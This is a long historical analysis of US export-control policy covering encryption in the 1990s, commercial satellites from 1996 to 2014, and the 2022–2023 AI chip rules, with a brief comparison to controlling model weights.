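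The agencies looked united in public, but declassified memos that the programmer John Gilmore obtained show doubts inside the Pentagon. *Some FOIA results re Clipper* (Gilmore, 1993) includes a memo of 30 April 1993 in which Ray Pollari, an acting deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote that it was "too late" to stop good encryption from spreading overseas. It had taken someone three minutes and 14 seconds to find the code for DES on the internet. The 3 May memo to the deputy secretary of defense left this out and noted that people abroad were not yet using DES widely. Another Pentagon official told the NSA that the assertions in its draft on export controls were "merely unsupported statements". This disagreement below the top level makes the later reversal much easier to understand.

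### Code in a book

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies spread over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss firm to develop its own version from a book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, Network Associates gave the Swiss firm no technical help and believed it had broken no law.

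Officials never claimed they could control code printed on paper, only the same code in electronic form. In 1994 they ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs was freely exportable but that a disk of the same programs needed a license. In a later executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), Clinton wrote that the government controlled software for its "functional capacity", not for any value it had as information. The distinction is reasonable, but anyone with the book could scan the code and run it.

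Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rule in court because he wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method online. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that the case was about free speech because courts almost never review export licensing decisions, so a would-be exporter has to claim that the government violated a constitutional right. Commerce, State, Defense, Energy, Justice, the NSA and the CIA were all defendants.

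Bernstein won in the district court without a trial, and on 6 May 1999 a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed with him. Judge Fletcher's opinion held that the rules worked as a "prepublication licensing scheme", and the majority treated source code as a form of speech. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (Hug (1999), in *Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). The government then loosened its rules, and the court sent the case back in April 2000 without rehearing it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*), so no appeals court opinion in Bernstein's favor remained.

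### Commerce takes over, and Justice gets a vote

In 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from State's munitions list to Commerce's list. Software companies had wanted this for years, but Clinton's order removed much of what made Commerce's list attractive. Commerce no longer had to consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products, because Clinton had decided that arguing about this in public could reveal secrets. State's licensing staff also moved to Commerce. The order gave the Justice Department a vote on encryption cases in the Operating Committee and in the two panels that hear appeals. Justice was one of six voting members and could be outvoted.

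The administration let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain. Commerce renewed each company's permission every six months if the company was making progress.

Officials and outside experts disagreed over this compromise. A National Research Council panel of sixteen experts, thirteen of them with security clearances, had just advised the government to make DES products easy to export and not to promote spare keys aggressively. In March 1997 William Reinsch told the Senate on behalf of Commerce that widely available strong encryption was in the national interest and "inevitable" (Reinsch 1997, *Administration Encryption Policy*). Six months later the FBI director, Louis Freeh, asked senators to require spare keys in encryption sold inside the United States. "What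 he proposed was not the administration's policy," Reinsch told reporters, according to Reuters. In 1998 the Secretary of Commerce called the policy right but its implementation a failure. For most of this period there was no interagency consensus, and the control lasted because the White House supported it.

### The agencies change their minds

Two White House officials, John Podesta and Jim Steinberg, led the talks that ended the dispute. As a first result, in September 1998 the administration stopped requiring a promise of spare keys for the export of 56-bit products. *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), a White House transcript, shows representatives of Justice, the FBI, Defense and Commerce endorsing the change. The FBI got support for a technical center to help police deal with encrypted evidence. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, explained that Defense needed strong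 encryption itself because 95 percent of the military's communications ran over public networks.

Defense and Justice still opposed the bills in Congress that would have gone further. But on 16 September 1999 the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after one technical review, to private buyers in every country except seven that it accused of supporting terrorism.

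Hamre said that Defense had written the first draft of the new policy. If so, the department did more than go along with it. But according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre was responding to a news report that the White House had abandoned national security, so he had a reason to stress the department's role. The policy's terms partly support his account. The government kept the technical review and added reports on where many products went, which Hamre said the bills in Congress would have removed. Companies also still needed licenses for many sales to foreign governments, and when a reporter asked why, Hamre replied, "Because we insisted on it."

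Attorney General Janet Reno had to change her position further. In July she had warned Congress about criminals who used commercial encryption. Now she said that more of them would use it, but that the FBI's technical center and existing legal powers should be enough. The Justice Department also wanted a law that would keep the government's decryption methods secret in court and give the center $80 million over four years. Clinton sent Congress the bill, but no member introduced it before that Congress ended. The government changed the export rules without it in January 2000.

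### What ended the control

Lobbying probably had the most influence on the timing. In 1998 more than 100 companies and organizations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. A House bill to loosen them gained 257 sponsors, a majority of the 435 members but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Its supporters also disagreed about what it should do, since two of the five committees that handled it had rewritten it to give the president more power over exports. *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* (McCullagh 1999) added that opponents in the Senate could easily have blocked it. Congress therefore could not make Clinton loosen the controls, but it could embarrass him. Diffie and Landau thought the administration changed the regulations itself to avoid losing control of them to a statute. They also pointed to Vice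 President Gore's need for support in Silicon Valley, though McCullagh doubted that technology executives cared about encryption as much as taxes on internet sales.

Bernstein's victory in the appeals court came too late to explain the 1998 changes. The district court had already ruled for Bernstein by then, but the case concerned only source code. The case may have influenced the part of the January 2000 rules that let people post freely available source code online if they told Commerce. The government had a reason to make this concession because it risked losing in the Supreme Court, and the concession then helped it end the case.

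Foreign competition grew. A 1997 survey counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and a 1999 study at George Washington University found more than 800 from 35 countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. But American products were harder to replace than these counts suggest. The National Research Council found in 1996 that very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software, and that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption abroad. Competition had a clearer effect after the main decision. In June 2000 the European Union freed encryption exports among its members and to close partners. On 17 July the United States removed the license requirement for sales to the 15 EU countries and eight others, as the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) announced.

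Copying over the internet weakened the control in practice. PGP reached foreign users while Zimmermann was under investigation, and free software written by volunteers in several countries had no single exporter for the government to license. But Pollari had already pointed out this weakness in 1993, so copying can't explain why the agencies waited until 1999 to give up the control.

The agencies' needs were mostly what changed in between. Online trade required strong encryption, and Defense wanted to buy ordinary commercial software that had it. Diffie and Landau add that officials had defended the controls by talking publicly about terrorists and drug dealers, since they could hardly talk about spying on friendly governments. Their proposals therefore moved toward court-ordered access for the police, which was of little use to the NSA, and the intelligence agencies lost interest. Diffie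 and Landau were interpreting secret deliberations from the outside, but their reading fits Hamre's account of who wrote the first draft.

The looser rules were more durable than the strict ones. A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the new Republican administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea.

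### Controlling a file

An export license identifies a product and a buyer, but someone who posts a file online doesn't know who will download it and ships nothing that a customs officer could stop. Each recipient can make more copies, so a government can control a file only while few people have it. Model weights are also files, and the 2025 control on them covered only unpublished weights.

Weights are nevertheless easier to control than encryption software, partly because they cost much more to make. One inexperienced programmer wrote PGP, whereas training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. As a result, few organizations have weights worth stealing, and a foreign rival can't recreate them in a few months from a published description. This advantage disappears if a foreign developer publishes a comparable model.

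Weights are also much larger. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Printing it would take more than a billion pages, so exporting it as a book is impractical. A connection of one gigabit per second, however, could send the file across a border in about four and a half hours. The file's size makes a theft easier for the owner to notice but does not prevent it.

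Finally, anyone with a personal computer could run PGP, but a large model needs servers. Holding those two terabytes in memory takes at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, though compressed versions of a model need fewer. A government that controls chip exports can thus limit what some thieves do with stolen weights, an option that officials in the 1990s did not have. Chip controls cannot stop a thief who already owns such servers or can rent them.

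## Commercial satellites, 1996 to 2014: when Congress fixes a control in law

Clinton moved communications satellites from State's munitions list to Commerce in 1996, the same year he moved encryption. State and Defense objected to the satellite move. Congress reversed it within three years and took away the president's power to repeat it.

### Why the list mattered

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites. This carried a security risk because China's Long March launchers and its intercontinental missiles share engines, airframes and other technology, so advice that helps a launcher fly straight can also help a missile. After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, Congress barred any such launch unless the president declared it to be in the national interest. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton made that declaration for 20 satellite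 projects, according to Kan's *China* (2003), a Congressional Research Service chronology.

In November 1990 Bush also ordered dual-use items off the munitions list unless their removal would jeopardize significant security interests. An interagency group spent more than a year reviewing the list item by item. For satellites, it identified nine sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming, motors that can restart in orbit, and direct links between satellites. In October 1992, control of commercial satellites with none of these features, about half of the total, moved to Commerce.

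The difference mattered in August 1993, when the Clinton administration imposed sanctions on China for sending missile equipment to Pakistan. State argued that the sanctions blocked all satellite licenses, while Commerce argued that they blocked none. Clinton accepted a National Security Council proposal that let two satellites on Commerce's list go ahead and held back five on State's. American satellite makers now had a strong reason to want all their products on Commerce's list, and the head of Hughes, one of the largest, lobbied Clinton against the sanctions.

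### The president overrules State

In 1995 another interagency group recommended that State keep control of satellites with sensitive features, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher agreed. Commerce appealed to Clinton, who reversed Christopher's decision in March 1996. When GAO reviewed the change, Commerce described it as the unanimous recommendation of Defense, Commerce and State. GAO replied that the departments became unanimous only after Clinton had decided. Agreement reached after a president's decision shows that officials accept his authority, but not that they have changed their minds.

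The objections affected the terms. Commerce required a license for every destination except Canada and promised to send every application to the other departments. The Operating Committee would decide satellite disputes by majority vote, the origin of the satellite exception in today's licensing law. But Defense still lost influence, because it had only one of the committee's five votes. Under the old system, it was one of two departments that decided, and State told GAO that it refused a license whenever Defense raised significant security concerns.

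Companies were also no longer subject to some sanctions, and State no longer had to notify Congress of their large sales. State returned four pending applications, two of them for launches in China, and told the companies to apply to Commerce. In September 1998 GAO told Congress that Commerce's system was designed to give more weight to trade, "implicitly accepting greater security risks".

### Two rockets explode

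On 26 January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded and destroyed the Hughes satellite Apstar-2. Hughes spent months working out why and gave its findings to the Chinese launch company. The Defense Department later concluded that the findings had shown Chinese engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the stress on a rocket's nose cone.

On 15 February 1996 another Long March rocket exploded just after liftoff, destroyed a satellite built by Loral and crashed into a village. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review committee that included Hughes. Chinese engineers attended its meetings, the second of which was in Beijing. On 7 May a draft report went to the participants, including Chinese officials. Three days later Loral's export control executive told the committee's chairman not to send the report to China.

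Loral itself reported the matter to State and Defense. It argued that the Chinese had already found the fault, a bad solder joint in the guidance system. American officials worried more about the methods used to diagnose failures. An interagency review in 1998 concluded that exposure to Western methods could make all Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable. The Bucy report had warned about this kind of know-how twenty years earlier.

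Officials disagreed about the damage. A Pentagon office concluded in 1997 that the companies had harmed national security, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no proliferation concerns. In 1999 the Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the missiles China had deployed, but thought what China had learned would help it improve them. Loral settled with State for $20 million in 2002 without admitting the charges. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 and acknowledged that the offenses were serious. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges against Loral or Hughes.

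*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2020) reports that several congressional officials blamed the looser satellite controls. The 1996 transfer was not at fault, because both explosions and both reviews came before it took effect. The 1992 division of licensing between the departments is harder to excuse. Hughes had a Commerce license for Apstar-2, and one Commerce licensing officer, without consulting State or Defense, allowed the company to give its report to the Chinese. Defense had no monitors at that launch because it sent them only when State had issued the license. The departments had agreed on the division after careful study, and none of them had closed the gap in oversight.

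### Congress takes the decision away

In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes. Clinton had just approved the export of another Loral satellite to China, although Justice's criminal division had warned that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. An internal Justice memo reportedly found no evidence that the donations had corruptly influenced Clinton, but by then the House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China.

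The final law was narrower. Congress put it in the defense act for fiscal 1999, which Clinton signed on 17 October 1998 even though he "strongly opposed" the satellite provisions. Every satellite and related part returned to the State Department's munitions list on 15 March 1999, and the president could no longer remove them. Commercial satellites became the only dual-use products that the law required the government to treat as weapons.

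The House had set up a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate the affair. The Cox Committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved their report on 30 December, more than two months after the law passed, so it strengthened support for the law but did not lead to it. The committee also wanted Commerce licenses to require the consensus of all the reviewing agencies. The White House replied that this would "hinder the deliberative process".

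Clinton's staff reportedly drafted an executive order that would have let Commerce appeal State's decisions on satellites. The chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to warn Clinton against it. The plan State sent Congress in January 1999 let Commerce comment on applications but not block them. Defense got a veto that Commerce could not appeal.

The new law undid both the 1996 transfer, which had been made over agency objections and had lasted about 28 months, and the 1992 transfer, which the departments had negotiated item by item. The objections did make the 1996 transfer easier to attack. GAO had put them on record in 1997, and Michael Maloof, a Pentagon licensing official who thought his superiors too lenient, gave information to the Cox Committee. But the departments' agreement didn't protect the 1992 transfer once exploding rockets and campaign donations had made satellites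 a national scandal.

### Fifteen years on the munitions list

The statute outlasted the administration that opposed it and survived two changes of party in the White House. Opponents tried to repeal it almost immediately, with bills in 2000 and 2001 that would have returned satellites to Commerce. In August 2001 the House International Relations Committee added a similar provision to a larger export control bill. The Armed Services Committee removed it in March 2002, and the House never voted on the bill.

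China's commercial launches fell from four in 1998 to one in 1999 and none in the next three years. The statute was only partly responsible, because President George W. Bush imposed new missile sanctions in September 2001 that blocked satellite exports to China anyway.

The statute also fixed details that officials would normally adjust. It required the government to monitor launches outside allied countries, whatever the risk. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), American companies in Russia had to guard the table that had held a satellite even after workers had moved the satellite to the rocket. The law did not require monitoring of discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket, though the departments considered those discussions much riskier.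 Defense could send monitors to them only at its own expense.

The departments also could not distinguish between friendly and hostile buyers. In 2011 Defense reviewed 1,935 licenses for satellite parts going to 36 close partners and approved 95.7 percent without conditions. About six were denied or returned for lack of information. Congress would face the same problem if it wrote chip controls into law, as some 2026 bills propose.

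### What the control cost

The State Department's munitions rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), still apply to American parts after export. A European company that put one American component in its satellite needed US permission to re-export the satellite. It could avoid this by buying all its parts outside the United States, and in 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites.

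The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) report *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) cites a 2007 study by BIS and the Air Force Research Laboratory that linked the control to a sharp fall in the American share of the market. Other sources measure the share differently. Kan reports the Satellite Industry Association's figures for orders, and *The Foreign Service Journal* (2025) reports a steeper fall.

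| Source | What it measures | Before the statute | After the statute | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 study | Manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | |
| Satellite Industry Association | Orders for geostationary satellites | 76% (1997) | 45% (2000) | |
| The Foreign Service Journal | Commercial satellite market | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) | About 50% |
| Hoffner | Manufacturing revenue | | | 69% (2013) |

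The 2007 study also estimated that American companies lost $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17 percent of their foreign sales but only about 1 percent of the industry's total revenue. The companies estimated these losses themselves, and they wanted looser rules. BIS had a stake too, because its parent department, Commerce, would regain the licensing if Congress changed the law.

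Hoffner thinks the damage is overstated. The American share had recovered to roughly its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, when State still controlled every satellite. Manufacturers record revenue in the year of launch, typically at least three years after the order, so much of the 2002 revenue came from satellites ordered before the statute took effect. The telecommunications crash after 2000 also badly hurt American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium alone launched 88 satellites between 1997 and 1999, which probably made the earlier American share unusually high.

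"ITAR-free" satellites are also weak evidence. State Department investigators found that the most profitable one, the Spacebus 4000 from Alcatel's successor Thales Alenia Space, had contained American parts all along. Suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had shipped them without the required licenses. Thales had given up the product line by 2013.

The figures for orders are the hardest to reconcile with Hoffner's argument, because orders respond to a new rule much faster than revenue does. But the counts are small, at 19 of about 25 orders in 1997 and 13 of about 29 in 2000. Kan also cites a 2001 GAO report that found similar licensing times at State and Commerce, though a foreign buyer might have feared State's rules on re-export more than the wait. American companies, especially makers of parts, probably lost some foreign customers because of the control, but the evidence that it ended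 the country's lead in satellites is weak.

Its effect on China is also hard to measure. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes from the history of satellite controls that they can slow a rival but seldom stop it, and that they become less effective as the technology spreads. By that reasoning, a control fixed by statute is most useful in its first years.

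### The departments agree, and Congress lets go

By April 2012, Defense and State, which had resisted the 1996 transfer, wanted Congress to return the decision to the president. They had concluded that most communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites were no longer critical to national security, and that foreign companies sold equivalents. They had also agreed with Commerce on the rules that would replace the munitions controls. Defense and State proposed that officials could later move an item to a lower level of control only if all three departments consented.

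Even then the departments could not act without Congress. The House passed a defense bill with a satellite provision that May, though The Space Review reported that some remained skeptical of reform after earlier disappointments. Congress restored the president's authority in the defense act for fiscal 2013, and most commercial satellites moved to Commerce's list in November 2014, more than fourteen years after the first repeal bill.

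Kevin Wolf of Commerce said in 2016 that Congress had made it a legal condition of the deal that the embargo on China stay the same. Under the departments' plan, a European satellite with less than 25 percent American content could go to most countries without Washington's permission. But the same satellite needed a license to go to China if it contained even one American connector designed for satellites, and the government would presume denial.

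The 2014 transfer was still in force in 2020, after a change of party in the White House. Unlike in 1996, the departments had agreed on the transfer beforehand and Congress had authorized it. But it also excluded the sales to China that had caused the scandal, so the departments' agreement may explain less of its durability than it seems to.

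## The AI chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It tightened the rules a year later. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State worked on both versions, and they seem to have disagreed less than the departments had over encryption or satellites. But President Biden had approved the policy before Commerce began to draft it, so it is hard to tell how far the departments agreed on their own and how far they were following his decision.

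### Analysts who joined the government

The magazine The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials and traced the policy to two institutions outside the government. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan of CSET, a Georgetown research center, wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to restrict China's supply of chips and chipmaking machines. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study what AI meant for national security, recommended export controls in 2021. Chris McGuire led the commission's research.

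By the end of that year, all four and CSET's former head, Jason Matheny, had jobs in the administration. They and other CSET alumni worked on the NSC staff and in the White House science office. Their instructions to start on chipmaking machines dated from before Biden took office, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. According to several former officials, Chhabra did much of the work to get the four departments to cooperate.

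Biden wanted narrow controls and told his staff to "use a scalpel". Sullivan called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government should restrict few technologies, but tightly. But four people remembered Biden saying "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China in general. Officials could have used these instructions to justify either a narrow rule or a broad one.

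Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, before BIS began work on the rule that spring, so the departments were mostly negotiating the terms of a policy he had already chosen. The same thing had happened with satellites in 1996, but State and Defense had opposed that policy, while no department seems to have opposed the chip controls.

In one part of the rule, BIS tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. Such changes need a unanimous vote, so Commerce, Defense, Energy and State must all have supported them. There is no similar record of agreement on the chip thresholds.

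Officials had hoped that Japan and the Netherlands would join the controls from the start, but talks with them moved slowly, and Nvidia was about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. A former official said that the exercises made the work more urgent but had not prompted it.

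### How the A800 escaped

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China only if the chip met two thresholds. Its processing performance, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers reaches that figure (300 × 16 = 4,800). The chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Speed between chips matters because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle.

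According to Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion such operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. BIS had set both thresholds just low enough to cover it. Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the TPP the same and sold the resulting chip to China as the A800. It did the same to the H100, whose TPP is about 15,800, to make the H800. For about a year, Chinese companies could buy the H800 without a license, even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

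Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said in January 2025 that "we had the parameter wrong," according to *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS. He recalled that almost nobody on the BIS team had ever made a semiconductor. They learned more from engineers Commerce later hired to run its chip subsidies, and from companies that build chips and AI models. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its best-known model at the time on H800s.

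BIS consulted its industry advisory committee before it issued the rule, and the other departments reviewed the draft. All the agencies agreed to the text but misjudged its effect, as they had with Wassenaar's control on intrusion software. This time, though, BIS could fix the rule within a year without asking other governments.

### The 2023 thresholds

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explained to its clients. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) relies on TPP and a new measure, performance density:

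- TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per operation)
- Performance density = TPP ÷ (area of the chip's logic in square millimeters)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula counts each one twice because manufacturers advertise it as two operations. The area includes only logic made with non-planar transistors.

BIS used the two measures to sort data-center chips into those that needed a license for China and those that companies could sell there after notifying BIS.

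| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS first |

After a notification, BIS had up to 25 days to tell the company whether it could export without a license. GAO reported that companies had used the procedure 66 times by late 2024.

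The density limit closes a loophole that a TPP limit alone would leave open. Suppose a company split the H100's design into seven smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 2,260, below the 2,400 line, and a buyer could combine seven of them to match an H100. But each would still have the H100's density of about 19, so it would need a license. If the company split the design into ten chips, each would fall below 1,600 and would not need a license, though linking that many would add expense and reduce speed.

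Nvidia took the opposite approach with the H20, its next chip for China. It kept the H100's large piece of silicon but left much of its computing capacity unused, which lowered both measures.

| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Performance density | License under 2022 thresholds? | License under 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
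| H800 | 400 | About 15,800 | About 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's TPP was 32 points short of 2,400. At 2,400, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS of sales, because the chip's density was well above 1.6. Its density was also just below 3.2, the threshold for chips with a TPP below 2,400.

Because BIS no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100 had. The chip was slow for training new models but well suited to running finished ones, a use that grew more important after 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required an export license for the H20 too.

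### Commerce loses an argument

Four former officials told The Wire China that the government spent months in 2023 debating where to set the new limit. One person said that Commerce, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the other three departments and the White House rejected the idea. Raimondo did not respond to the magazine. The debate is well supported, but only one anonymous source described the proposal.

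If the account is right, a majority set the threshold and Commerce had to publish a rule it had argued against. By law Raimondo only had to consult the other departments, so the White House's support for them was probably decisive. Estevez remembered Sunday calls with Raimondo and Sullivan about a single parameter, which also suggests that the White House strongly influenced the thresholds.

The same source said Raimondo favored other parts of the 2023 rule, including its wider geographic reach. BIS had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, so it extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, and to many countries from which chips might be diverted. Applications for most of those countries had a presumption of approval. BIS also asked for comments on whether to regulate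 cloud providers that rent out chips, but did not regulate them in that rule.

### Controlling chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and they can go from there to China without entering the United States. The first Trump administration faced this problem after it put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. Suppliers said that their goods were not American exports because they had not been shipped from the United States. In 2020 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to some foreign-made goods, to cover those suppliers' goods.

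The 2022 version for AI chips has three conditions. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The first condition is met if TSMC uses certain American technology or software directly, or makes the chip in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. The second is met if the chip is above the performance thresholds, and the third if TSMC knows that it is going to China. If all three are met, TSMC needs an American license, even though no American company is buying or selling anything.

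BIS wrote a similar rule for parts going into Chinese supercomputers and another, covering more products, for the 28 listed organizations. It explained that ordinary controls would miss many supercomputer parts because companies make them outside the United States.

The last step is the weak point because a manufacturer may not know who its customer is. In October 2024, news broke that TSMC might have unwittingly made chips for Huawei, and BIS responded with a rule that put chip factories under closer scrutiny. Smugglers can also buy finished chips in a country where the sale is legal and carry them to China. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Estevez said that BIS's 175 or so agents were too few to stop this, but he thought smugglers could not supply as many chips as China needed. He was more worried about the renting of chips in foreign data centers.

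### Dutch and Japanese controls

The United States could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking machines by itself because ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan also make them. The Dutch and Japanese governments hesitated, so the administration published its own rule first. Estevez called this a "down payment" to show the allies that American companies would bear costs too. Mastanduno thought this kind of leadership by example had worked best in CoCom.

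In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with Dutch and Japanese officials at Blair House, and by the end of the month both governments agreed to join. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. The three governments still disagreed about which tools and Chinese companies to restrict, and whether engineers could keep servicing machines already in China. The Wire China reported that the American rules were stricter on each point. Estevez maintains that the negotiations achieved "close to parity" and that the allies restricted major repairs, which mattered more than routine servicing.

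In these talks, the Dutch and Japanese knew that Washington could apply the foreign direct product rule to their machines. Estevez preferred to negotiate, partly because Japan hosts American forces. But some governments would rather Washington had imposed the rule, because they could then have blamed Washington for their companies' lost sales. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking machines, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

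Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI but was also following the United States, because it could accept losing sales but not a conflict with Washington. This kind of agreement depends on continued American pressure, but the controls are Dutch and Japanese law, so a new American president cannot repeal them.

### What the companies got

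The three largest American makers of chipmaking machines, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, argued that the rules helped their foreign rivals. They hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-known lobbyist, and sent many letters to Congress and federal agencies. A person familiar with their talks said the companies cooperated enough to persuade officials to write narrowly targeted rules, which let them keep doing a great deal of business in China. The person thought it might have been a mistake.

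Nvidia did worse. A former senior Commerce official said that the company had opposed any line and might have had more influence over where it was drawn if it had accepted one. BIS banned the A800 and H800 within a year. Nvidia's sales in China still almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, but their share of its revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent as sales elsewhere grew faster.

Companies also won smaller changes through the formal comment process. BIS received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule. It simplified the performance calculation, made clear that the rule did not cover equipment such as internet routers, and gave companies 30 days before most of the 2023 changes took effect. It refused a longer delay because of the risk of stockpiling.

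By the end of 2024, lobbying had led to minor changes in the control but had not removed the main restriction on AI chips. Nvidia had more success in 2025, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appealed directly to President Trump.

### The growing yard

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, gives the fullest version of the critics' case in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*. He argues that officials never clearly defined "advanced" technology, so the set of restricted technologies kept growing. In 2022, they restricted tools for making 16- and 14-nanometer chips, when the leading factories were already at 7 and 5 nanometers. They tightened the limits on AI chips after Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with them, then required licenses for the H20, which complied with the new limits.

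Triolo adds that the government did no cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 rule. He cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls were expensive for the American companies whose technology they were supposed to protect. He also argues that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry and to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American missiles depend on. Triolo's firm advises companies on China, so he has a professional interest in the question, but his history of the thresholds is accurate.

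Estevez replies that China set out to make its own chips in 2015, before the rules, and would have spent the money anyway. That answers the claim that the controls caused China's effort but not the claim that they sped it up, since Chinese chip designers gained customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia. Estevez has the better argument on rare earths. China restricted them in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and had not done so after the chip rules of 2022 or 2023.

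The controls cost American companies money, but Estevez thinks slowing China's military use of AI is worth it. He expects the controls to lose their value once China can make comparable products, and said in 2026 that it could not yet do so. Allen had heard in late 2024 that only 20 percent of the AI chips from SMIC's main production line were usable. Such reports support the controls on chipmaking machines more than the controls on chips, which Chinese companies could get around for a year by buying the H800.

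The rules grew partly because Nvidia designed chips to sit just under their thresholds. When a company does this, the government must either move the threshold or let the control lose much of its effect. Each time it moves the threshold, officials have to agree again, as they did with difficulty in 2023. Thea Kendler, who oversaw BIS's licensing and rule-writing under Biden, said officials had done their best with information that kept changing.

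### What was still in force in late 2026

The basic restriction had survived a change of party in the White House. A company still needed a license to send chips above the 2023 thresholds to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, as BIS confirmed in May 2026. The controls on chipmaking machines had also survived. The Trump administration tightened one in August 2025, when it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licenses to ship equipment to their own Chinese plants.

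These rules outlasted most of the arrangements that produced them. In 2025 the administration closed the NSC directorate that had shaped the controls, and BIS lost at least 30 percent of its export policy and licensing staff.

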